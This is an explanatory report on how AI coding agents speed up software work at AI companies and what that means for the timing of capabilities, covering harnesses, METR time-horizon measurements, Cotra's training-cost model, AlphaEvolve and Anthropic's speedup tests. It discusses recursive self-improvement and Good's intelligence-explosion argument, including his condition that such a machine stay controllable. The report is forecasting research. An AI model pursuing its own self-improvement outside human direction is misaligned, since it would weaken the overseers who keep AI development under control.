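# Using Early Advanced AI Systems to Write and Improve Software, and What It Does to the Timing of Capabilities

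## What it means for an AI system to write and improve software

Companies that develop AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend much of their effort writing software. They use it to prepare training data, run experiments before a large training run, train the models, and measure what the finished models can do. Since about 2023, models have been able to help with programming, so developers can use one generation of AI to help write the code that will produce the next. New capabilities may then appear sooner than if people had written all the code. How much sooner depends on the kind of software work and on how quickly developers can tell whether a change helped.

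An *early system* is an AI system good enough to do useful software work, but not yet better than its developers at every part of AI research. The public systems of late 2026 all fit this description. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Early systems can contribute to this process long before they could carry it out alone.

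### Models, harnesses and agents

A *model* here is a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software first turns the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, and software turns them back into text. A model on its own can propose code but cannot run it, so it gets no feedback on whether the code works.

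The *harness* supplies what is missing. It is an ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, files, tests and, when needed, a fresh start. An *agent* is a model that, with the help of a harness, runs code, reads the results and takes further steps without a person prompting each one. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, repeats a formula current among programmers, "coding agent = AI model(s) + harness", and argues that the harness dominates the behaviour a user sees, even where two products share a model. (Usage is loose. Bolin calls the harness itself the agent.)

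Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program's login code, an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. The session might run as follows.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the programmer's request, a list of available tools and a note on which folders the agent may change.
2. The model responds with a tool call, such as a command to display a file. The harness executes the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
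3. After a few files, the model calls for the existing tests. Some fail, and the error messages go into the prompt.
4. The model writes an edit. The harness applies it and runs the tests again, and perhaps a style checker finds a fault in the new code, which calls for another edit.
5. The tests pass. The model produces a message to the programmer instead of a tool call, and the loop ends.

A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each one makes the prompt longer. Each model has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. When a Codex session passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. This may remove details that a later step needs, since nobody can be sure in advance which ones those will be. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one remedy, which is to keep a complete log of the session outside the context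 window, from which the harness can fetch earlier events. Projects that last for days need such a log much more than ten-minute repairs do.

The test suite in the login example is a *verifier*, an automatic check of whether a piece of work succeeded. A timer is another, if the aim is speed. Verifiers differ in how much they catch. Ordinary tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so code can pass them all and still be wrong. The proof-checker, which the engineer Eric Drexler discusses in *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, is among the strictest verifiers. The program comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, and a small, simple algorithm accepts or rejects the proof. An AI system can then try any number of approaches, because a bad attempt wastes only search time. Someone still has to state correctly what the program should do, which Drexler regards as a major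 bottleneck.

### What a developer can hand over

Very little of the software at an AI company lies outside the reach of such agents. The main kinds, with an example of each, are these:

- Routines that run on the chips, which programmers call kernels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a test task that consists of speeding up a trading tool with custom kernels while preserving everything the tool does. Understanding AI gives the time a human programmer needs as about eight hours.
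- Training code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an exercise that the company sets each new model: make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks.
- Data pipelines, the programs that collect and clean what a model learns from. An agent might write a filter that removes duplicate documents.
- Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do. An agent might write the program that puts a thousand questions to a new model and marks the answers.
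- Research infrastructure. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, the company's model Claude tried one setting after another until it had isolated the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, against the two or three days that Anthropic considers normal.
- The agent's own harness. An agent can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model and then rerun a set of tasks to see whether more of them succeed.
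- Products that bring in money for more compute. In April 2026 Claude delivered over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface a thousandfold.

The engineer in charge of those 800 fixes estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic counts the fixes among work that would otherwise not have happened, so the estimate does not mean that the company saved four years. Many similar figures call for the same caution, because an agent can do a lot of work that nobody was waiting for.

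### Three routes to earlier capabilities

*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas. *Software progress* is improvement in AI that comes from better algorithms, data, training methods and harnesses rather than from more compute. Forecasters combine the two into one measure, *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress.

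Suppose a developer trained a model last year with 100 units of compute. This year it has 300 units, and better algorithms and data let each unit do what two did before. The new training run has 300 × 2 = 600 units of effective compute by last year's standard, with a factor of three coming from chips and a factor of two from software. Suppose also that this sixfold yearly growth would continue anyway, and that an early AI system then finds one extra improvement that doubles efficiency again. Every capability that depends on effective compute alone arrives earlier by the time a doubling would otherwise have taken, which is log 2 / log 6 of a year, or a little over four and a half months. The lead stays at that length unless the system keeps finding improvements that people would not have found in the same period, and forecasters disagree about whether such gains compound.

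When an AI system improves the software used to train models, training becomes cheaper or faster. The same chips do more work in the same number of weeks, or the developer reaches a given level of capability with a shorter run.

Better code can also let researchers run more experiments each week. Much of AI research is trying a change on a small model and looking at the result, and an agent can write the code for the trial, start it, watch for crashes and tabulate the outcome. Sometimes better code reduces the number of trials needed. Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives the example of choosing a model's training settings, where smarter search methods often take a tenth or less of the resources needed to try every combination on a grid. But experiments also use compute, so a team whose chips are already busy gains little from having more experiments ready to run, and more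 from choosing well among them. This skill is usually called *research taste*, and it includes choosing problems and experiments and judging which results to trust. Anthropic still considers it an area where people have the advantage.

Finally, a developer can leave the model as it is and improve the tools around it. Better instructions or a better way of carrying notes from one session to the next may let the model complete a task it used to fail, without any further training. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving a single model as a possible way around long training runs, though they find it unclear how far this can go. Gains from better tools can be temporary. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so its engineers added resets to the harness. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not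 stop early, and the resets became "dead weight". A harness that makes up for a weakness the next model won't have brings a capability forward by at most one model generation.

Products that earn money take longer to have an effect, because the revenue pays for chips and data centres that take years to manufacture and build. A developer can use improved software almost at once.

Faster programming does not guarantee equally faster AI progress, so the two need separate terms. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance raises the useful output of a person or team. *Acceleration* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier reference period. A team that writes code four times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for results, so considerable uplift may bring only slight acceleration.

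### One test, or a long series of them

A *design-test cycle* is one round of proposing a design, building it and testing it. Speeding up a single routine takes one such cycle, or many independent ones. The agent rewrites the routine, a test compares its output with that of the old version, and a timer measures the difference in speed. If the new version is wrong or slow, the agent can discard it without affecting anything else. A developer with enough compute can run a thousand attempts in parallel and keep the best.

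*Long-running development* is a software project of many dependent design-test cycles, in which each change builds on earlier ones and can break them. Building an operating system is an example. An operating system manages a computer's memory, files and devices for all other programs. Its file system relies on its memory manager, and both must work with the code for every disk and keyboard. A poor decision in the first week may not come to light until the tenth, when other parts depend on it and a repair will break them. The tests have to grow along with the system. A thousand agents working in parallel could not finish in an afternoon, because much of the work cannot begin until other work is done.

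Agents need a different kind of harness for such projects. In an early experiment at Anthropic, one agent broke a product description into a list of tasks, and a second agent implemented them one feature at a time, leaving files that the next session could use to continue the work. The company concluded that harness design substantially affects how well agents do at long programming work.

The length of a single test matters as much as the number of tests. Testing a physical product such as an engine or a drug may take months, while testing a small program takes seconds. But some software is slow to test. A developer can edit the code for a large training run in a minute, but the only full test of whether it produces a better model is to complete the run, which takes weeks, and according to Chan and colleagues three months or more for some current runs. Developers get around this by testing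 ideas on small models first, though ideas that work at small scale may fail at large scale.

### Good's machine and Drexler's workshop

The idea that machines might speed up the making of better machines is older than any program that could do it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1962) observed that programmers could now change their programs "in minutes rather than weeks", and he expected work on AI to grow exponentially over the following eight years or so. He guessed that machines able to design much better ones would arrive in 1978. No such machine had arrived by then, even though programmers could still change their programs quickly, so the time it took to change a program was not what held the field back.

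Three years later, Good (1965) made the more famous argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

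The argument is short because a machine defined as surpassing people at everything must also surpass them at designing machines. It is much less clear what follows from an early system, which is better than people at some parts of that job and worse at others. Good touched on this stage, and thought that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people and machines in very close partnership would probably perform the best intellectual feats, with the machine contributing speed and accuracy and the person contributing imagination.

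Drexler starts from that middle stage, in which people direct AI research and development while AI tools take over or ease one task after another. Progress comes from this whole process of many separate tasks, rather than from a single machine that rewrites itself. The model case is the calculation of gradients, which give the effect of each small adjustment on a neural network's error. Training a network requires gradients, and researchers once derived the formulas by hand for every family of models. Then a program called Theano and its successors took over the derivations, and many more people could build neural networks. Drexler holds that easing one bottleneck yields only incremental change, but that breaking all of them "would mean a revolution".

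Drexler describes a mechanism but does not measure it, so the account doesn't establish how fast the change should go. At Anthropic, a single general model now speeds up training code, tracks down crashes and repairs interfaces. This differs from a picture of many specialised tools, though Drexler allows for it by describing language models as general interfaces that write code and use the other tools. People still choose the goals, much as Drexler describes.

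### From snippets to delegated work

In 2023, an engineer at Anthropic who wanted a chatbot's help would ask for a few lines of code, copy them into a text editor, run them, and paste the error message back into the chatbot, steps that a harness now automates. During 2025, coding agents took over this loop and began to write and edit whole files.

The usual measure of the change is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Anthropic has since put the doubling time at roughly four months. By its account, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of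 an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of twelve hours. At a 50% success rate, half the attempts at twelve-hour tasks fail, so someone or something has to check the work.

By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and engineers there had largely moved from writing code themselves to directing and reviewing Claude's work. They could give an agent a goal without specifying the method, and the agent could delegate hours of the work to other agents.

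## How one design-test cycle and long-running development differ in what they imply for timing

Forecasters have tried to predict when AI agents that can already do hours of work will be able to do weeks of it. They treat the length of a task as a measure of its difficulty. On this view, AI masters single design-test cycles first and long-running development later, and the dates depend on how quickly it becomes able to handle longer tasks. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra made such an argument in 2020, based on the feedback a model needs during training. METR's time horizon, introduced five years later, is based on what finished models can do.

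### Feedback as a cost of training

Cotra's report is nicknamed "Bio Anchors" because it used the brain's computing power as a guide to how large a model would have to be to transform the economy. The cost of training such a model depends heavily on what Cotra called the *effective horizon length*. This is the amount of data that a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse, according to the definition reproduced in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, each roughly the amount of data a person takes in during one second.

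The horizon is very short for predicting the next word of a text, because each prediction can be checked right away against the actual word. It might be years for running a company, and even then luck would make the result harder to interpret. Cotra listed several other things that lengthen the horizon besides the time an action takes to play out, including sparse or noisy feedback and rare but very important situations.

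In simplified form, the compute needed for training is

C = F × H × N

where F is the compute that the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and N is the number of horizon-length samples that training requires, which rises with the size of the model. Take F = 10¹⁵ operations per second and N = 10¹³ samples, round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. If ten seconds of experience are enough to judge a change, training takes 10²⁹ operations. If it takes an hour, the bill is 3.6 × 10³¹. A month of work, at 167 working hours, comes to about 600,000 seconds, and training on feedback that slow would take 6 × 10³³ operations, or 60,000 times as many as in the ten-second case. With effective compute growing sixfold a year, as in the earlier example, a developer could afford the hour-long horizon a little over three years after the ten-second one, and the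 month-long horizon after about six.

Taken at face value, this suggests that AI would speed up routines years before it could build an operating system. Cotra was more cautious and made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons, because training on short tasks might be enough for long ones.

Training on short tasks has carried over to long ones to a large extent. Models trained mainly on short feedback have completed software tasks that take people many hours. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed in 2025 that perhaps 90% of a model's training went to predicting the next token and another 9% to simple coding problems and short essays. Long tasks could not supply practice on the same scale, because a billion ten-hour video games would take more than a million years to play.

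One reason is that developers added a second training stage, in which a model works through a whole task and a verifier scores only the outcome. Feedback takes longer to arrive, but the model already has most of the component skills, so this stage needs far fewer samples than training from scratch would. Another reason is that a twelve-hour programming job contains hundreds of small design-test cycles, each with its own error messages. An agent can use this feedback as it works, even if nobody trained it on twelve-hour jobs.

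Cotra's ordering therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. The difficulty of checking work now seems to hold a skill back more than the length of the work does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress in capabilities had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. A researcher can choose a direction in an afternoon, but it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good.

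### What METR times and how it fits the curve

METR's time horizon and Cotra's quantity both have "horizon" in their names, but METR's measures the length of task a finished model can complete, regardless of how quickly it received feedback during training.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks that take people from a few seconds to 30 hours. One of the shortest is picking the shell script out of four file names. A 56-minute task is writing a program that converts data files from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and collected over 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. The researchers had no human times for 21 of the longer tasks,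 so they estimated those lengths themselves.

Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and each run counted as a success or a failure. To these results Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit gives each agent a 50% time horizon h, which is the value of t at which p is one half, and a parameter β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizons lay close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. They doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

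The definition of a time horizon excludes work that is long only because it contains many independent tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem. The time horizon is therefore relevant to long-running development because it is meant to measure work whose steps depend on earlier ones.

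Task horizons have since been doubling faster. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and on the new version the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days, or a little over four months. The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) that added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the results of that update as showing that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

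At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, and earlier forecasts have proved too conservative. Based on the original seven-month trend, the AI Futures Project had expected week-long horizons in 2030. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a January 2026 prediction that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours, or about one working week.

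### Where the tasks run out

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it had at the time. Fitting the curve's 50% point requires both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite took people eight hours or more, up from 14 before. Once an agent can do most of those, few tasks remain that it usually fails, so a difference of two or three tasks can move the horizon by hours. METR also had to guess the human time most often for the long tasks.

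The 95% confidence interval around Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how the fit handled regularization, a standard way to keep estimates from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. Data were thin even in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell.

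The slope of METR's trend is much more reliable than the individual time horizons. If METR overestimated how long people take on every task, all models' horizons would shift together and the doubling time would hardly change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, a bias the reanalysis could not address.

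The gap between the suite and the work a developer would like to hand over is larger. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a program can score. The people who set the human times had no prior knowledge of the code. In a small experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and that agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held generally, a twelve-hour task would take an insider between about forty minutes and two and a half hours. Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with no clear feedback, though Kwa and colleagues found that they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks.

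One of the paper's main authors adds, in a later note for METR, that none of the tasks involves working with other people, as most projects that last for months do. It is therefore unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an agent can complete a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do so with no feedback, and nothing in the suite would distinguish the two.

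Figures from inside AI companies suggest that agents' time horizons are much shorter on real research than on METR's suite. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, by the company's own count. That puts the 50% horizon on such work at perhaps two or three hours, against a week on METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds a much wider gap. An estimate based on METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the latter must be about twelve minutes. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours are extrapolated from a different index of capability and some tasks that employees give agents may be impossible for anyone, which would lower an 80% horizon in particular.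 But no plausible correction for these problems would remove a factor of a hundred, so a one-week horizon on METR's chart is not a good reason to expect that agents can be given a week of ordinary research.

In its November update, METR tried to test some of this harder work by asking models to design new evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Its staff judged none of the results useful, but they rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar."

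### A thousand attempts and a thousand steps

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a faster version of some routine on each attempt. If the developer runs a thousand independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. An agent that fails on almost every attempt is therefore good enough, provided that attempts take little time and compute and a verifier reliably picks out any that work.

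Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a project succeeds only if every step is right, because each step depends on the ones before. The agent would succeed 37% of the time on a project with a hundred steps, but almost never on one with a thousand (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%). This is the main reason AI should become useful for single design-test cycles earlier than for long-running development. It can be useful for single cycles while it is still very unreliable.

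Nobody writes a large program without testing it along the way, however, and tests change the result. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that tests catch and the agent then repairs. An error survives with probability e(1 − r), and a project of n steps succeeds with probability

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e) and repairs 99% of those errors (r), one step in ten thousand leaves a lasting error, and a thousand steps succeed about 90% of the time. The agent has an even chance of completing a project of roughly 0.69 / (e(1 − r)) steps. That is 69 steps without repair, about 690 with 90% of errors repaired, and about 6,900 with 99% repaired. Raising the repair rate from 98% to 99% halves the number of lasting errors and so doubles the length of project the agent has an even chance of completing.

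There is some evidence that repair is where agents have improved. METR observed in 2025 that they seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. When Kwa and colleagues read through a sample of failed runs, they found that an early version of GPT-4 had gone on repeating an action that did not work in 12 cases out of 31. For the later model o1 the count was 2 out of 32. (It gave up too early more often, in 16 cases against 8, though it was failing at harder tasks.)

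The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any error left unrepaired makes the program fail. Neither is quite true. Most programs that work still contain bugs. But the errors that tests miss tend to share a cause, such as a misreading of what the program is for, and a model that misreads a specification may repeat the mistake in its tests. Repairs can also introduce new errors. A project's actual repair rate depends at least as much on its tests as on the model, so a developer can sometimes extend what an agent can do by writing better tests, without changing the agent.

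### A constant rate of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model of METR's data that has the same form as the calculation for dependent steps. An agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom runs the same risk of decay in every minute of its existence. The time horizon is then a half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

An AI system succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and an eighth of the time on tasks three times as long. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of t = 0.32h, about a third of the 50% horizon.

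Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. METR's published figure was about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon rather than the predicted third. Ord's model also overestimates the 80% horizons of earlier AI models, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

So the agent failed more often on short tasks than a constant risk would imply, given how well it did on long ones. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task carried the same risk per minute, all of them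 should have had mixed results. A mix of easy and impossible tasks produces a success curve that drops early and then flattens, even if each task has its own constant failure rate. Ord's model may therefore describe a single project fairly well but the whole suite poorly.

METR's side of the comparison also has a weakness. The logistic curve has only two parameters, so its upper and lower ends cannot be fitted separately, and better results on very long tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon, according to the note for METR. The 70-minute estimate therefore depends partly on the choice of curve. METR's suite cannot be used to estimate a horizon at 99% reliability, which a developer would want before leaving an agent alone with a training run. Such an estimate would require around 300 varied tasks at each length, nearly all free of faults.

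### Gradual and abrupt arrival

The effects could be gradual because agents rarely work alone. A system that cannot finish a project may still do much of it while people catch its mistakes, and each improvement then saves them a little more time. The effects could also be abrupt because, when steps depend on one another, a small gain in reliability makes much longer projects possible. The earlier thousand-step project can illustrate both cases. Suppose a reviewer checks the work after every 50 steps, catches any mistake, and sends the faulty block back to be redone.

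| Steps free of lasting error | Chance that the agent finishes alone | Average number of reviews with a person's help |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 33 |
| 99.5% | 0.7% | 26 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 21 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 20 |

Someone who watched the agent work alone would see no new capability for a long time, and then see one appear over one or two improvements. The reviewer would see the largest saving at the start, when twenty or thirty reviews replaced a thousand steps of writing, and only modest savings afterwards. How abrupt the change is therefore depends on whether human help is available and takes little effort. It takes little when a reviewer can judge a block quickly, and much more when mistakes come to light only weeks later, as they often do in long-running development. The note for METR gives another reason to expect gradual change. An agent with twice the time horizon may need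 half as many interventions, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take a person longer to sort out.

The shape of the success curve also matters. If horizons double every four months, then in the year before the 50% horizon reaches 167 hours, the chance of completing a 167-hour project rises from 0.4% to 50% on Ord's curve, but from about 22% to 50% on a curve as shallow as the one fitted to Claude Opus 4.6. The measured curves therefore suggest a gradual arrival, at least on average across many projects. The change may still be sudden for any one project, since GPT-5 either always or never completed most of the tasks near its horizon. A company with hundreds of projects would see steady growth in the number that agents can finish, while a company waiting for a particular piece of software could find that one model never completes it and the next always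 does.

AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 forecast, has a different argument for abruptness. People manage long projects with a set of general skills, such as planning, keeping notes, and noticing that an approach has failed. Someone who has these skills can run a two-year project about as well as a one-year project. An AI system should therefore need more new skills to go from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks, and each doubling of task length should come faster than the last. The group also notes that people usually do better on a hard task when given more time, while an AI system's score levels off, as one would expect if it still lacked some of these skills.

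The note for METR accepts that time horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, but objects that nobody knows how soon. In AI Futures Project's own model, changing one parameter, for how the difficulty of each doubling changes, can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, so the expectation of faster-than-exponential growth does not settle much about timing.

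Doubling times have fallen from 210 days to around 110, as the argument from general skills predicts. The same fall would occur if developers had simply begun to train models on long agentic tasks and were making the easy gains. *METR Time Horizons* adopted this second explanation early in 2026 and expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once such training made up a sizable share of compute spending. The November figure shows no slowing so far. If the doubling time keeps shrinking after that share has levelled off, the argument for abruptness will be much stronger.

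Sudden jumps between models would point the same way. Greenblatt saw no very large ones up to August 2025, despite much bigger training runs, and took this as evidence of fairly steady progress. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about twelve hours, up from about five for its predecessor, which had been released within the previous two and a half months. This apparent jump may be mostly noise, because the two models' confidence intervals overlap from 5.3 hours to over 20.

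Testing successive models on the same long projects would give better evidence. If 80% horizons began to catch up with 50% horizons, or if a slightly better test suite turned a project from hopeless to routine, dependence would be the main constraint and one should expect more surprises. If the hours of human help per project fell by a steady fraction with each model, the gradual view would be right. Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild whole programs, has suitable long projects but does not include human help. The note for METR proposes measuring that help by recording how long programmers spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves. This requires screen recordings or detailed logs from real work, which a benchmark does not provide.

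## Speeding up code against a fixed test

Making existing code run faster is the easiest software work to give an early system. A developer decides beforehand what the code must still do and how to time it, so each attempt is a complete design-test cycle. If agents make new capabilities arrive earlier at all, they should do so first in this kind of work.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind built the AlphaEvolve system for this kind of work. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps.

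1. From a database of programs that it has already scored, it picks one as a parent and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with any background the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes edits, each made up of a passage of existing code and its replacement. In 2025 a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied a large number of ideas, and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, supplied occasional better ones.
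4. The harness applies the edits to the parent, and evaluators run the resulting child. Easy tests come first, so a broken program fails cheaply.
5. Promising children go into the database, which keeps some variety as well as the best scores.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the model as the source of mutations. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The search program behind such results took 15 successive mutations. When Novikov and colleagues made the model start from the original program every time, the results were clearly worse.

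The attempts therefore depend on earlier ones, unlike the thousand tries in the earlier calculation. They still differ from long-running development because every candidate is a complete program with its own score. A bad edit wastes only the time it took to test, since the parent program is still in the database.

### A faster routine for training Gemini

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel that multiplies matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations that come before and after. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve looked for a better one by timing each candidate on Google's AI chips. The rule affected only how the kernel divided the work, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong. Novikov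 and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's real users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and used the other half to check that the new rule worked on other shapes too.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. According to the paper, finding the rule took days of automated experiments, while engineers would have needed several months. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the accompanying announcement, puts the engineers' time at weeks. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this was a small example of a model speeding up the training of its successors.

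AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It also made a kernel used to run a finished model 32% faster, and it removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, though Google's ordinary design software found the same saving independently.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool for designing the company's chips. In two days it produced better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This took three weeks and nearly 6,000 candidate programs, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026).

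Google sells AlphaEvolve and has little reason to publicise runs that found nothing. More broadly, METR (2026) complains that reports of AI contributions to optimisation problems favour successes, and that few allow a comparison with the human effort the same gain would have taken.

### Amdahl's law

A 23% gain in the kernel became a 1% gain in training because the kernel takes up only a small part of the training time. The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let the routine account for a fraction f of it. If the routine becomes s times as fast, its share of the time shrinks from f to f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The speedup of the whole job is the old time divided by the new:

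S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

However large s becomes, S can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

The kernel's share of Gemini's training time, f, follows from the two figures. Making the kernel s times as fast saves a fraction f(1 − 1/s) of training time. That saving was about 0.01 and s was 1.23, so f was about 0.01/0.187, or 5%. The estimate is rough because the 1% is rounded, but it implies that even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%.

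| Routine's share of the time | Routine 1.23× as fast | 4× as fast | 52× as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01× | 1.04× | 1.05× | 1.05× |
| 50% | 1.10× | 1.60× | 1.96× | 2× |
| 90% | 1.20× | 3.08× | 8.52× | 10× |

If AlphaEvolve had made every part of training 23% faster, training as a whole would have been 23% faster. A developer therefore gains more from modest improvements to many routines than from a large improvement to one. Klarna's doubling of speed is much larger than Google's 1% partly because it refers to the whole training pipeline. Speeding up a single component could have doubled the overall speed only if that component took up at least half of the original time. Klarna's code had probably also received less attention from specialists than Google's.

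The law also applies to people's work. Anthropic observes that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became a new bottleneck.

### Anthropic's repeated test

Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the training code of a small model, and it keeps the task fixed so that it can compare one model with the next. The code runs on an ordinary processor, without AI chips. Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists the average speedups up to April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports a re-run of the task, and Data Science Dojo gives that model's score as 69.6×.

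| Date | Model | Average speedup | Share of the original time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9× | 34% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 6.1% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30× | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52× | 1.9% |
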